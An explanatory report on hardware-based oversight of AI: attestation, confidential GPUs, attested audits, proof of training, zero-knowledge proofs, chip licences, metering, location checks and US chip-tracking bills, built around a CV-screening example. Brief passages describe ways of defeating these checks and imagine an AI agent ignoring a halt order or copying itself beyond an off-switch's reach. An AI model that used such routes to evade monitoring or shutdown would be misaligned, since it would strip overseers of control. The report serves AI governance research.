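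Every legitimate update also changes m. A vendor that installs a security patch will fail the check unless the auditor has already approved the new value, so a failed attestation is a reason to ask questions but only weak evidence of cheating.

NVIDIA describes attestation as typically a one-time event at start-up, and the measurement covers only what the machine had loaded by then. An approved program could pass the check and then download any model from the vendor's file server. To close this gap, the program must itself hash the model it downloads and include that hash in a signed statement.

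### Protected areas on processors and AI chips

A check at start-up proves little if the machine's owner can alter the program in memory afterwards. Trusted execution environments are meant to prevent this. The processor encrypts the protected area's memory with keys that the operating system never holds, and it detects attempts to change the contents. Intel's older version, SGX, protects a single program. Intel's TDX, AMD's SEV-SNP and Amazon's Nitro Enclaves protect a whole virtual machine, which is a simulated computer with its own operating system. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) notes that this change removed much of the memory shortage that had kept AI models out of such environments. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* lists further versions from Arm and IBM.

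Large models do most of their computing on GPUs, outside the processor's protected area. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) explains how NVIDIA extends the protection to the GPU. The GPU runs only firmware that NVIDIA has signed. The driver in the protected virtual machine and the firmware in the GPU agree on a session key, then encrypt everything that passes between them. Neither can access the other's protected memory, so they exchange the encrypted data through a shared area. Anyone who controls the host can read that area but sees only encrypted data. The GPU accepts programs only after attestation succeeds. When this protection is on, NVIDIA also disables debugging access and the performance counters, because an attacker could use the counters to infer what a program is doing.

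### Multi-chip support and speed in 2026

Many large models don't fit on one GPU. Schnabl and colleagues wrote in 2025 that protected GPUs couldn't yet work together, and older surveys reflect the same limit. But according to NVIDIA's current documentation, eight Hopper GPUs (H100 or H200) can join one protected virtual machine, although the data they exchange with each other are unencrypted. On the newer Blackwell chips, up to eight GPUs can join, and the links between them are encrypted as well. NVIDIA's *Supported Platforms* lists the B200, and its *Release Notes* add the B300. All the GPUs in a server must belong to the same protected virtual machine, so a vendor can't run an attested screener on four of them and ordinary work on the other four.

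NVIDIA advertises that its next generation will extend protection to a whole rack, the Vera Rubin NVL72, which contains 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs. This is the company's own description, and the published speed tests cover the earlier Hopper and Blackwell generations.

Eight GPUs are enough to run most models. A model with 400 billion parameters needs about 400 GB of memory at one byte per parameter, and eight B200s have about 1,460 GB of usable memory between them. Training takes many more GPUs. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) puts the hardware for a leading model at more than 100,000 H100s. Even in racks of 72, that would be about 1,400 racks, and a verifier would have to combine their attestations and make sure that nobody had connected an undeclared machine.

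Confidential computing reduces speed only slightly when engineers set it up well. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) ran the same work with the protection on and off, on one server with eight B200 GPUs. They work for Confidential.ai, which has a commercial interest in showing a small slowdown.

| Work | GPUs used | Loss of speed |
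|---|---|---|
| Running a model | 1 | Under 1% |
| Running a model | 4 | About 1.5% |
| Running a model | 8 | About 3% |
| Training a model | 8 | 10–13% |
| Running a model, unsuitable software settings or workload | Varies | 30–40% |

*The Serialized Bridge* (2026) traced the slowdown in protected mode to the link between the processor and the GPU, and found that a B300 still multiplies matrices at 99.8 percent of its normal speed. Asad and Grunseid found that sending the GPU one command over that link took 3.45 microseconds without protection and 15.7 with it. In their simulation of a model producing text, each step needed about 181 commands. Protection made a step take 2.4 times as long when the software sent the commands one at a time, but only 4 percent longer when it sent them as one bundle. Training slows down more because the GPUs constantly exchange data and must encrypt all of it.

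NVIDIA advertises 98 percent of normal performance. Its own table for the B300 shows losses of 1.0 to 7.5 percent, averaging 3.9 percent, and only two of the 14 test settings reached 98 percent. The CV vendor would hardly notice either the advertised loss or the average one. Asad and Grunseid didn't measure how long attestation and start-up take, and they assumed that the protected area was secure.

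### Safety tests inside protected hardware

Developers guard their models and auditors guard their test questions, so Schnabl and colleagues designed a procedure in which both send their secrets to a protected area instead of to each other:

1. The protected area starts from published software, creates a fresh pair of keys, and attests to the software and the public key.
2. The developer encrypts the model with keys that only the protected area can recover. The auditor does the same with the test code and questions.
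3. The protected area runs the test and outputs one overall result.
4. It signs the hashes of the model and the test together with the result, and the signed statement goes into a public log.

The signed statement has the form

Sign(H(model), H(test), result)

When a customer later uses the model in another protected area, the software there compares the model's hash with the hash in the statement and stops if they differ. Each answer comes with a signature linking the model, the question, the answer and the audit result. An employer could then show that a score of 41 came from the model that passed the audit, not the version the vendor retrained in May.

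Schnabl and colleagues ran the prototype on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, using an eight-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, a freely downloadable language model. They gave it 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks, which tested general knowledge, summarising and toxic output. Nitro Enclaves had no protected GPU, so everything ran on ordinary processor cores. The protected model handled 1.84 tokens (pieces of words) a second, compared with 202 on an unprotected GPU. An audit of 100,000 tokens would take 15 hours and cost $5.80 in the enclave, compared with about eight minutes and 12 cents on the GPU. The paper's summary gives the cost as 21.7 times that of a GPU, but that figure is for an unprotected processor. At the paper's prices, the protected version cost about 48 times as much as the GPU.

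These figures overstate how slow the method would be now. Most of the gap comes from using CPUs instead of GPUs, and the B200 tests suggest that protection itself adds only a few percent of overhead. Even at the old speed, an auditor could run a small set of well-chosen questions overnight.

A more lasting problem is that the prototype tested a compressed copy of the model to save memory. The copy answered 51.4 percent of the knowledge questions correctly, compared with 58.9 percent for the uncompressed model on the GPU, although a different context size also contributed to the gap. The procedure lets a developer audit the compressed copy and then serve the full model, with a signed statement that the copy was made from it. The customer then has an exact record of the audit, but the results only approximate the full model's performance.

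By November 2026, the idea had been tested on a commercial model. *Double Blind Evals* (2026) reports a test of Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on an H100 in Google's cloud, using private questions from a safety benchmark supplied by the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute and MLCommons, an industry consortium. In a second test, Singapore's AI safety institute used its own secret prompts to look for harmful content specific to the country. Google kept its model secret from the testers, who kept their questions secret from Google. The tests show that the arrangement works between real organisations with secrets to protect, but Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite is one of Google's smaller models, so it remains unclear how well the arrangement would work for the largest systems.

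### Attesting properties of a model

Developers often publish a model card, a short document that describes a model's data, intended use and test results. They write it themselves, and a customer can't tell whether the figures are true. *Laminator* (Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues, 2024) uses protected hardware to sign individual entries in the card. A script inside the protected area takes a measurement, and the hardware signs the result together with hashes of whatever the script measured. An auditor who has approved the script can then rely on the result without seeing the model or the data.

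Their scripts attest four main kinds of property:

- **Data:** for example, the share of women in a training set
- **Training:** this model came from this data set with these settings
- **Test results:** accuracy, fairness, or resistance to deliberately misleading inputs
- **Single outputs:** this model gave this answer to this input

For fairness, the script can compute

|P(rejected | group A) − P(rejected | group B)|

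which is the gap between two groups' rejection rates. If the CV screener rejects 80 percent of younger applicants and 84 percent of older ones, the gap is 0.04. The vendor could then give every employer a signed statement containing the hash of model 4.2.1, the hash of the test set and the figure 0.04, while the CVs in the test set stay private.

Duddu and colleagues tried this on census records, photographs of faces and film reviews, using models with 12,290 to 14.7 million parameters. Measuring and signing added at most 2.05 percent to the time needed to analyse a data set, 0.32 percent to training and 0.35 percent to an accuracy test. The baseline was the same work already running in a protected area, so these percentages leave out the extra time added by moving it there, which was large on the processors of the time. One text model with only two million parameters took about two and a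 half days to train.

Signing single outputs looked slow by the same measure, adding between 39 and 3,955 percent to the time. The highest figure comes from a tiny model that needed less than a millisecond to answer, while an attestation took about 29 milliseconds. For the CV vendor, 50,000 attestations a day at 30 milliseconds each would take 25 minutes of machine time. The vendor could also attest one signing key at start-up and sign each score with that key. In the experiment, this cut the added time to between 17 and 117 percent.

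*PAL*M* (2026) extends property attestation to large language models, using Intel's TDX and an H100. It adds a way to measure data sets that are too large for protected memory and that training software reads in random order. It also includes the GPU's attestation in the evidence.

### Bad tests, unlawful data and other machines

A valid attestation can establish which code ran, which test it ran on which model, and what result it produced. An auditor needs other evidence to answer almost any other question.

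A chip can prove that a vendor ran a fairness test even if the test is poor. If the vendor's test set contains 5,000 CVs from applicants under 40 and 20 from older ones, the hardware will still sign the resulting fairness figure. Duddu and colleagues write that attestation guarantees which computation took place, not that it was correct. For weak test sets, they propose that an outside body examine the set and issue a certificate, which the verifier checks together with the hardware's signature. This reintroduces human judgement, but one body can make that judgement once for many vendors.

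The training data may be unlawful. A hash shows that the vendor trained on a particular file of two million CVs, but a chip cannot determine whether the vendor had any right to them. That depends on contracts, consent and data-protection law.

The vendor may also run a different model on another machine. It could send 49,000 applications a day to the attested server and 1,000 to an ordinary one, and every attestation from the attested server would still be genuine. As with unlogged scores, the employer's software can prevent this by rejecting any score without a signature from the attested model. A secret training run has no customer to make this check, because the developer keeps the product to itself.

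### Proof of training

Ansari (2026) observes in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom all rely on developers' own figures for the computing power used to train a model. None has an independent technical way to check that developers have disclosed every relevant training run. If all training took place in protected areas, the hardware could sign the hashes of the data, the settings and the finished model, as in Duddu and colleagues' experiment. Researchers have looked for methods that require less of the hardware for a run on 100,000 chips.

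Hengrui Jia and co-authors proposed one in 2021 under the name "proof of learning". The trainer saves the model's parameters at regular intervals and records which data it used in between. A verifier picks some of the intervals, starts from the saved parameters W(t), repeats the training up to the next save, and checks that

distance(W′(t+k), W(t+k)) ≤ δ

where W′ is the verifier's result, W is the trainer's, and k is the number of training steps in the interval. The tolerance δ is necessary because the same training on different chips gives slightly different numbers. Repeating 1 percent of the intervals costs about 1 percent of the original computing. The trainer also has to store the saves. A model with seven billion parameters takes up 14 GB at two bytes each, so 1,000 saves need 14 TB.

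The method has two serious drawbacks. The verifier needs the training data and the parameters, which are the developer's most valuable secrets. Also, according to Duddu and colleagues, later research showed that a dishonest trainer can easily evade the check. The tolerance makes this easier, because a forger's saves only have to be close enough.

Yonadav Shavit's 2023 proposal aims to detect hidden training runs. Each AI chip would occasionally store a hash of the model parameters it was working on. Inspectors would read the hashes from a random sample of chips, and the owner would have to produce training records that account for them. If a developer with 100,000 chips used 1,000 of them for a secret run, a sample of 300 chips would have a 95 percent chance of including at least one of those 1,000. Governments would also need to know where the chips are, because inspectors can't sample chips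 in an unknown data centre.

Ansari rates proof of training, along with meters and enforcement built into chips, among the least mature of 20 hardware mechanisms for governing AI. He cites an estimate that development would take 18 months to four years, and that it would take another four years for enough of the new hardware to be in use.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof shows mathematically that a computation was correct without revealing the secret data used in it. The CV vendor would first publish a commitment to its model, which works much like a hash. For each score, such as the 41 given to this CV, the vendor could then prove that the committed model produces it, and the auditor could check the proof without seeing the model. The security rests on mathematics, so she would not have to trust a chipmaker, and a stolen hardware key would not help a forger.

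The proofs take much longer to make than to check. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) tested zkLLM, one of the better-known systems, on a language model with seven billion parameters. One proof took 388.3 seconds to make and 2.36 seconds to check. If the vendor needed one such proof per application, making proofs for 50,000 applications would keep about 225 machines busy for a full day. Other systems are slower. *DiFR* (2025) cites one that needs 2,646 seconds for every token of output from a model of the same size.

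Sampling makes this far more practical. Suppose the vendor commits to the model and to all of a day's scores, and the auditor then picks 300 applications at random. By the sampling formula for audits, she has a 95 percent chance of catching a vendor that used a different model for 1 percent of applicants. The 300 proofs would take about 32 hours of machine time, so two machines could finish them in a day. The vendor has to commit first, because if it knew the selection in advance, it could use the right model for those 300 alone.

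Researchers also sample within a single computation. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) proves only some of a model's layers, and completed one run on a model with 70 billion parameters. The lighter scheme in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* puts all the model's intermediate values into a Merkle tree and opens a few of them for the auditor. Committing takes 5.8 milliseconds and checking takes 12.44. But the scheme depends on an assumption about how different models' internal values differ, which is less well tested than standard cryptography, and its proofs disclose some of the model's parameters.

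Proofs about training are harder because training repeats the computation a huge number of times. Duddu and colleagues cite a 2023 system that took 72 seconds for a single pass through about 262,000 records with one of the simplest statistical models. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) certifies the outcome of training instead of proving every step. It produces a certificate for a language model in 41 to 59 seconds, and an auditor can check it in under half a second. That is a large advance since Ansari's assessment in April, and it removes much of the objection that such proofs take too long. However, a proof about one declared model still can't show that the developer trained no others.

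For routine scoring, attestation takes only 25 minutes of machine time a day, while proofs would require 225 machines. The vendor would have the most reason to use proofs where the auditor doesn't trust the hardware.

### Attacks on protected hardware

Chipmakers do not promise that protected areas are secure against someone with physical access, although RAND's page repeats a vendor's description of them as "tamper-proof against physical access". In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University showed that someone with physical access to a server could defeat the current protections of both Intel and AMD. Earlier attacks of this kind had worked only on machines with an older type of memory. According to SecurityWeek, the new attack also breaks attestation for NVIDIA's GPUs, because that attestation depends on the protected virtual machine on the processor.

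The chipmakers responded that their guarantees don't cover such attacks. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) left the company's earlier statement to that effect unchanged, and AMD announced in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it planned no fix. NVIDIA's white paper covers "basic physical attacks" but excludes "sophisticated physical attacks" and attempts to make the machine unavailable. However, AMD issued protective updates from December 2025 against a different physical attack that it also treated as outside its guarantee, according to its *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*.

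Some flaws fall within the guarantees. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with Fabricked* reports one that let a dishonest cloud operator forge attestation reports. Researchers at ETH Zurich told AMD about it in August 2025, and AMD published guidance in April 2026 and issued patches for three generations of processors. Attestation helps with the repair because a verifier can remove the old firmware from the approved list and reject any machine that still runs it. But an auditor may be unable to tell whether a report from before the patch is genuine.

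The exclusion of physical attacks matters more for legal evidence than for the product's original purpose. A bank that rents a protected server wants to keep its data from the cloud company's staff and software, and the cloud company has little to gain from taking its own machines apart. When attestation serves as evidence of compliance, the suspect may own the machine and have months to work on it undisturbed. An owner who extracts the signing key can sign any r and any m, and the maker's certificate will make the forgery look genuine until someone discovers the theft and revokes the key.

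The CV vendor can reduce this doubt by renting its server from a cloud company with no stake in the audit. The vendor's staff would then never touch the chip and would need an accomplice at the cloud company to attack it. Trusted Computing Group makes a similar point about chipmakers and cloud operators, but adds that cloud operators increasingly build their own chips, which puts both roles in one company. Schnabl and colleagues' prototype had that weakness because Amazon supplied both the machine and the root of trust. They suggest running the same audit on several makers' hardware so that each reader can choose which signature to trust. However, breaking any one of those systems would then be enough to leak the model and the test questions.

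A large AI developer often controls its own data centres, and may have far more to gain from cheating. Ansari argues that because nobody can make tampering impossible, hardware for such cases should aim to make it evident, as the International Atomic Energy Agency's seals and inspections do. Brundage and colleagues' highest assurance level also includes physical inspections.

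## Stops and limits enforced by hardware

Attestation can show an auditor what a machine is running, but it doesn't stop the machine. For decades, factories have used other hardware to do that. The most familiar example is the emergency stop, a red button on a yellow background that a worker can hit with the palm of a hand.

### Emergency stops on machinery

IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, requires an emergency stop to override every other function in every operating mode. In the traditional design, pressing the button breaks a circuit, which opens the switches that supply power to the motors. The control program plays no part, so the stop works even if the program has crashed or keeps sending commands to run. A cut wire also breaks the circuit, so it stops the machine instead of disabling the button. Newer machines may use safety-rated electronics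 instead of plain wiring. Releasing the button must not restart the machine, and someone has to give a separate start command.

The standard defines three stop categories. The right-hand column gives a rough equivalent for the CV screener.

| Category | On a machine | On the screener's server |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Power to the motors goes off at once | Someone pulls the plug |
| 1 | The motors bring the machine to rest, then the power goes off | The software holds outgoing emails and saves waiting applications, then the server shuts down |
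| 2 | The motors bring the machine to rest and the power stays on | The software stops scoring but keeps running |

An emergency stop must be category 0 or 1, depending on the machine's risks. Category 2 is unsuitable because it leaves the motor powered, so a fault could restart it.

Many motors can brake a heavy load only while they have power. Suppose a large grinding wheel stops in 6 seconds under power and takes 90 seconds to coast to rest without it. A category 0 stop, which cuts the power at once, would leave the wheel turning for 84 seconds longer than necessary. Cutting the power to a lifting magnet is worse, because the magnet drops its load. A category 1 stop avoids these problems by keeping the power on until the machine has stopped, but it relies on the motor controller, which may be the faulty part. Designers therefore often add a timer that cuts the power after, say, eight seconds,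 whether or not the wheel has stopped.

The CV vendor could copy this arrangement. Its stop button would first tell the software to hold all emails and save the queue. Thirty seconds later, a relay (an electrically operated switch) would cut the server's network connection. This would stop even an agent that ignored the instruction to halt, provided it ran only on that server and couldn't reach the relay's controls.

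### Chips that need a licence to run

Most proposals for stopping AI chips would have a chip shut down unless someone keeps permitting it to run. Engineers call this a deadman's switch, after the handle a train driver has to hold down to keep the train moving. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) explains that nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to chips that are offline, shielded and in an unknown location.

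*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (2024) describes a version that might work on existing chips within a year. The chip's firmware, its built-in control software, disables the chip unless it has an unused licence from a regulator. This requires three security features. The chip must verify its firmware, or the owner could install firmware without the licence check. It must reject older firmware, which would also lack the check. And it needs protected memory that survives a restart, to record which licences it has used. NVIDIA's H100 appears to have all three. An attacker with expensive equipment might still get round the check, but would struggle to do so on thousands of chips.

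An expired licence can slow a chip instead of stopping it completely. Ansari describes a RAND scheme in which the chip falls back to 1 percent of its normal performance. A cluster of 100,000 such chips would do the work of 1,000, and a 90-day training run would take nearly 25 years. A CV screener that normally scores a day's applications in one hour would take 100 hours. It would still reject applicants, but more slowly, and applications would pile up.

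Petrie's own design avoids relying on one piece of firmware. It spreads thousands of small "security blocks" across the chip, each controlling something essential, such as adding numbers or routing data:

1. When the chip powers on, every block has an allowance of zero.
2. Each block generates a random number and sends it to the authoriser, probably through the chip's owner.
3. The authoriser signs a licence for that number and returns it.
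4. The block checks the signature and raises its allowance.
5. Each operation reduces the allowance by one, and at zero the block stops doing its job.

The random number prevents anyone from reusing an old licence, as it does in attestation. The block contains only the public key for checking signatures, so an attacker who takes the chip apart finds no secret.

Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, mostly for checking the signature. An H100 has 80 billion transistors, so the share taken up by 10,000 blocks would be

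10,000 × 40,000 ÷ 80,000,000,000 = 0.5%

To use the chip without a licence, an attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the working circuits beside them. Petrie aims to protect against unauthorised use of 10,000 chips or more, for instance by a secret project with a billion dollars, so an attack that takes weeks per chip would be tolerable.

Ansari thinks 40,000 transistors may be too few once designers add protection against attackers who measure a block's power use or disturb its voltage. Doubling the size would still leave the blocks at 1 percent of the chip, so the extra area seems acceptable. Ansari also reports that nobody had manufactured the design or tested it against physical attack by April 2026, which is a bigger concern than the size.

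Under this scheme, a data centre with 100,000 chips would have a billion blocks. If each needed one licence a day, the authoriser would have to sign about 11,600 a second, so almost all approvals would be automatic. To cover network failures, Petrie suggests licences that last for days, with satellite links or hand-carried storage devices as a backup. But long licences don't help after a power cut, because every allowance returns to zero when the chips restart. A data centre that lost its power and its network link at the same time would stay out of action until someone carried its random numbers out and the licences back.

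### Counting the computation

Regulators could require a meter on the chip that counts operations, instead of relying on developers' own reports of how much computing they use. A limit could then halt the chip when the count reached an agreed total. Ansari compares three ways to build one.

The cheapest way to meter a chip's use is to adapt the performance counters that the H100 already has. They count operations, memory use and data transfers, but engineers designed them for debugging, and firmware can access them. NVIDIA also switches them off in protected mode, so a developer that wanted both attestation and metering of this kind would need a different arrangement.

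Petrie's security blocks could also serve as a meter, since each already counts down its allowance. They have no shared protective casing, so an attacker can reach each one on the chip's surface.

The third way is FlexHEG (Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantee), a design by Petrie and co-authors. A separate "guarantee processor" sits with the AI chip inside a sealed enclosure and monitors all instructions and data entering or leaving the chip. It could count operations, record hashes of the training data, or require an operating licence. If sensors detect that someone is opening the enclosure, the processor erases its secret keys and can permanently disable the chip by blowing tiny fuses. Engineers can protect one enclosure better than 10,000 scattered blocks, but an attacker then has to defeat only that enclosure. Nobody has published how much a chip would slow down if all its data passed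 through a second processor. According to Ansari, the designers are confident that some variant is feasible, but expect early versions to compromise on security.

Whichever meter regulators choose, a count for one chip says little about a training run. Suppose a law set a limit of 10²⁵ operations per run, and a regulator divided it equally among 100,000 chips. Each chip could then perform 10²⁰ operations. At 4 × 10¹⁴ a second, it would reach that figure in

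10²⁰ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 250,000 seconds, or about 2.9 days

even if it spent the whole time scoring CVs. The meter therefore has to know which job each operation belongs to, and it has to combine counts from all the chips that worked on that job. That is much harder than counting.

### Limits on linking chips

Training a large model requires many chips that exchange data quickly, so another idea is to restrict the links between them. In one proposal, a chip could communicate at full speed only with an approved group of chips, and at no more than 1 GB a second with any others. O'Gara and colleagues suggest encrypting the links, which would also let a verifier see which chips are working together.

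New training methods weaken this idea because they exchange data less often. Ansari mentions INTELLECT-1, a model trained on separate groups of chips that synchronised only once every 38 minutes. A model with ten billion parameters takes up 20 GB at two bytes each, so sending it once over a 1 GB/s link would take 20 seconds, less than 1 percent of that interval. Sending a model with 400 billion parameters would take over 13 minutes, which would slow training but may not prevent it. A much lower limit would hamper training more, but it would also hamper scientists who link chips to simulate the climate. Ansari found no analysis of which limit would stop training but permit climate simulation.

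These limits could also be useful to the chipmaker. O'Gara and colleagues note that some customers buy NVIDIA's gaming chips and connect them to train AI, which violates NVIDIA's terms of service. A hardware limit would let the company enforce those terms. It might also help NVIDIA charge more for its data-centre chips. That possibility gives buyers a commercial reason to distrust controls that governments promote for safety.

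### Location checks

A location check is meant to show whether a chip is still in the country for which its exporter had permission. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it and replies, and the server measures how long this took. Since no signal travels faster than light, the chip's distance is at most

distance ≤ speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2

Light travels about 300 km in a millisecond. If a server in Singapore receives a chip's reply 4 milliseconds after sending a request, the chip is within 600 km, which rules out mainland China. A slow connection can make a chip look further away than it is, but never nearer. Honest owners with poor connections may fail the check, so an inspector shouldn't treat a late reply as proof of smuggling.

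Ansari reports an estimate by Brass and Aarne that a software version would need several dozen servers and cost less than $1 million over several years. Dorsey (2026) argues for location checks in the commentary *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* and says that engineers have demonstrated the method on H100s.

The calculation holds only if no other device can sign the answer. If a smuggler extracts the chip's secret key, a laptop in Singapore can reply in 4 milliseconds in place of a chip in Shanghai. Location checks thus depend on the same root of trust as attestation, and an owner with time and tools could compromise both.

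### Ansari's review of 20 mechanisms

Ansari surveyed research from 2022 to 2026 on controlling AI through computing hardware, and engineering work on chip security. He merged overlapping proposals into 20 mechanisms: seven for monitoring, six for verifying claims and seven for enforcement. He rated each mechanism's readiness by its most advanced public version and chose the more cautious rating when sources disagreed. Some mechanisms got different ratings for different versions.

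| Level | Meaning | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | Products or working prototypes exist | Inspecting data centres, export controls, cloud companies refusing a customer |
| Near-term | Needs engineering, but no basic research | Location checks in software, a register of chips |
| Requires R&D | Plausible, but without a working prototype | On-chip metering, FlexHEG, off-switches |
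| Speculative | A concept with no clear way to build it | Link limits inside chips, training runs that need several parties' signatures |

His main finding is that the mechanisms an international treaty would most need are the least mature. A national regulator can already use cloud companies' billing records and order the companies to cut off a customer. Rival states that don't trust each other's records would need meters, proof of training, FlexHEG or off-switches, none of which was ready. Physical inspection is an important exception, since a treaty would need it and inspectors could start now.

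Ansari also worries that such hardware could arrive too late. Governments can mandate it fairly easily while a few companies make all the advanced chips, but he estimates that this concentration could erode enough to matter by about 2032, or by 2036 in a more optimistic scenario. If developing and spreading the hardware takes five and a half to eight years from April 2026, it would arrive between late 2031 and 2034. Only the fastest schedule would be in time if the concentration erodes by about 2032.

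These ratings are one author's reading of published work. Ansari acknowledges that he didn't formally consult a panel of experts, and that chipmakers or intelligence agencies may have more advanced unpublished designs. At least one rating also rests on old information. He marked attestation down partly because protected GPUs couldn't work together, but those in eight-GPU servers now can. His broad ordering is still believable, because a location check needs only software on existing chips, whereas off-switches and FlexHEG need new hardware that nobody had built.

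### Stopping a system and disabling a chip

People use "kill switch" to mean either an employee's power to stop one AI system or a government's or chipmaker's power to disable chips remotely. These powers serve different purposes, and having one doesn't mean having the other.

If a recruiter notices that the CV screener has rejected every applicant over 50, she needs the stop function that Article 14 requires. It has to work within minutes and stop the screener only for her company.

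To use Petrie's off-switch, she would have to persuade whoever issues the licences, perhaps a regulator or a group of governments, to withhold the next one. If the current licences last three more days, the screener will process another 150,000 applications before it stops. The chips will then fail for the vendor's 499 other customers too, and for any other program on the same server. Petrie's blocks work by making the overall computation faulty once parts of the chip stop, so the screener may return wrong scores for its last few minutes, which would be worse than returning none. Rejection emails already waiting on the mail server would still go out, and the vendor could move its model to licensed chips elsewhere.

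A vendor that cited licensed chips as its stop function would therefore have shown only that somebody can eventually disable the chips. Likewise, a stop button in the data centre would not prevent the use of smuggled chips, because the smuggler would control it.

A large AI developer might combine the two powers by issuing licences for its own chips. Its engineer on duty could then stop a model even if the model had taken over the ordinary software, as long as it hadn't copied itself to other people's machines. The licences would have to be short for this to work quickly, but the chips would also stop whenever a network failure outlasted their licences. With five-minute licences, the engineer could stop everything within five minutes, but a broken cable could also do so. A developer whose model serves hospitals might reasonably choose a local emergency stop with a controlled shutdown instead.

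### Objections to remote control

An off-switch creates a new target for attackers. Chips for sensitive American systems would contain the same mechanism as chips for export. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* warns that hackers who found a flaw in it could locate government and military chips or disable them. Petrie also warns that if someone destroyed every copy of the licensing keys, all the chips that depended on them would stop permanently, and that a thief who copied the keys could license any chip. His remedies include keeping backups in several places and using different keys for different batches, so that one theft doesn't unlock every chip.

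NVIDIA publicly opposes the idea. In an August 2025 company blog post, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.*, its chief security officer, David Reber, argued that any built-in means of disabling a chip is a weakness that attackers will eventually find. He contrasted such mechanisms with the feature that lets people find or erase a lost phone, which the owner controls and can turn off. NVIDIA has a commercial interest in selling chips without such controls, but the distinction is a good one. A stop controlled by a deployer differs from one controlled by a regulator in much the same way.

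The post came after China's internet regulator summoned NVIDIA on 31 July 2025 to explain possible "backdoor" risks in the H20, a chip NVIDIA had designed for the Chinese market. The regulator referred to calls by American lawmakers for tracking features. NVIDIA denied that its chips had backdoors. No American law required location checks at that point, so the proposals alone had been enough to raise doubts about the product.

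Other countries also have reason for concern, because a government whose hospitals and banks run on American chips would be giving Washington the power to switch those chips off. Ansari points out that the International Atomic Energy Agency, which supporters often cite as a model, inspects nuclear sites with its members' consent and can't shut them down remotely. He also lists possible abuses at home, where an oppressive government could cut off its opponents and established AI companies could press for licensing rules that exclude university researchers or smaller rivals.

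One reply is to share the keys, so that a chip runs only if enough parties sign its licence. Ansari suggests that requiring all or a majority of a group of governments to approve could reduce any one party's control. With a majority rule this is right, but with a unanimous rule it is wrong. If k of n parties must sign, then

n − k + 1

parties can stop the chips by refusing. Take five governments. If three signatures are enough, it takes three refusals to stop the chips. If all five must sign, a single refusal is enough, so every member gets its own off-switch. A unanimous rule makes sense for approving an unusually dangerous training run, where the safe default is not to start. It is a poor rule for chips that run hospital records.

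Another reply is to publish the design. FlexHEG recommends open-source components, so that a buyer's engineers could check for hidden functions. The engineers would also need to know that the factory had followed the published design. Petrie suggests auditing the final design, then taking apart and photographing a random sample of the finished chips. A sample of 300 would probably reveal an alteration present in at least 1 percent of all the chips, but not one that the manufacturer had made in a few chips for a particular customer.

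Tamper evidence is meant for states that attack their own chips. For companies and criminal groups, Ansari asks only that cheating cost more than compliance. A state laboratory can edit the circuits of a single chip, but editing thousands would cost too much. Tamper evidence works under a treaty whose members admit inspectors. It helps less against smuggling, because inspectors can't check a chip for signs of tampering if they don't know where it is.

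### The American bills on chip location

The Chip Security Act is the main American bill on location checks. According to Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling*, its cosponsor Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who used to design chips, originally wanted regulators to track exported chips and prevent unlicensed ones from starting up. The draft bill was milder. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, says the draft avoids mandatory kill switches, bans features that could disable a chip without due process, and calls only for a feasibility study on slowing chips down.

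The location requirement has become looser too. The US Congress text of May 2025 gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on the chips it covered. The version that a House committee passed in March 2026 allows a year and calls for "reliable verification" of whether someone has illegally diverted a chip. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, a blog post by a writer without legal experience, points out that the department could choose periodic on-site audits instead of signals from the chip. Owners who know when the auditors are coming can move chips in or out, so Rehman wants random or short-notice visits, as in nuclear inspections. The March text also limits the requirement to techniques that are feasible on the day the law takes effect. Read literally, that would excuse exporters from using any better method invented later.

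In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes NVIDIA, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster says NVIDIA's staff told him in technical discussions, though never in writing, that tracking was feasible, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026). NVIDIA did not respond to requests to confirm his account. In December 2025 it had already announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers monitor their chips across data centres and could indicate which country a chip is in.

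The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, adds that trade associations want proof that location checks work worldwide before any law requires them, but that nobody can gather such proof without deploying the checks. The evidence favours Foster's claim that a chip can report its location. However, demonstrations with cooperative owners don't show whether a chip can still do so reliably after a smuggler has tampered with it.

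The Chip Security Act is now close to becoming law. *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) reported that a senior House Republican released the text of the annual defence bill on 8 December 2026. The text includes new requirements for businesses to track their chips, and the House could vote on it within days. The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reported on 9 December that Congress was on track to pass the Chip Security Act in the defence bill, along with two other bills on exports to China. Momentum had grown after lawmakers questioned NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about the diversion of chips to China. NVIDIA had helped to remove a different export measure from the previous year's defence bill. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*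 (Chow, 2026) reported that Beijing objected to all three bills in July.

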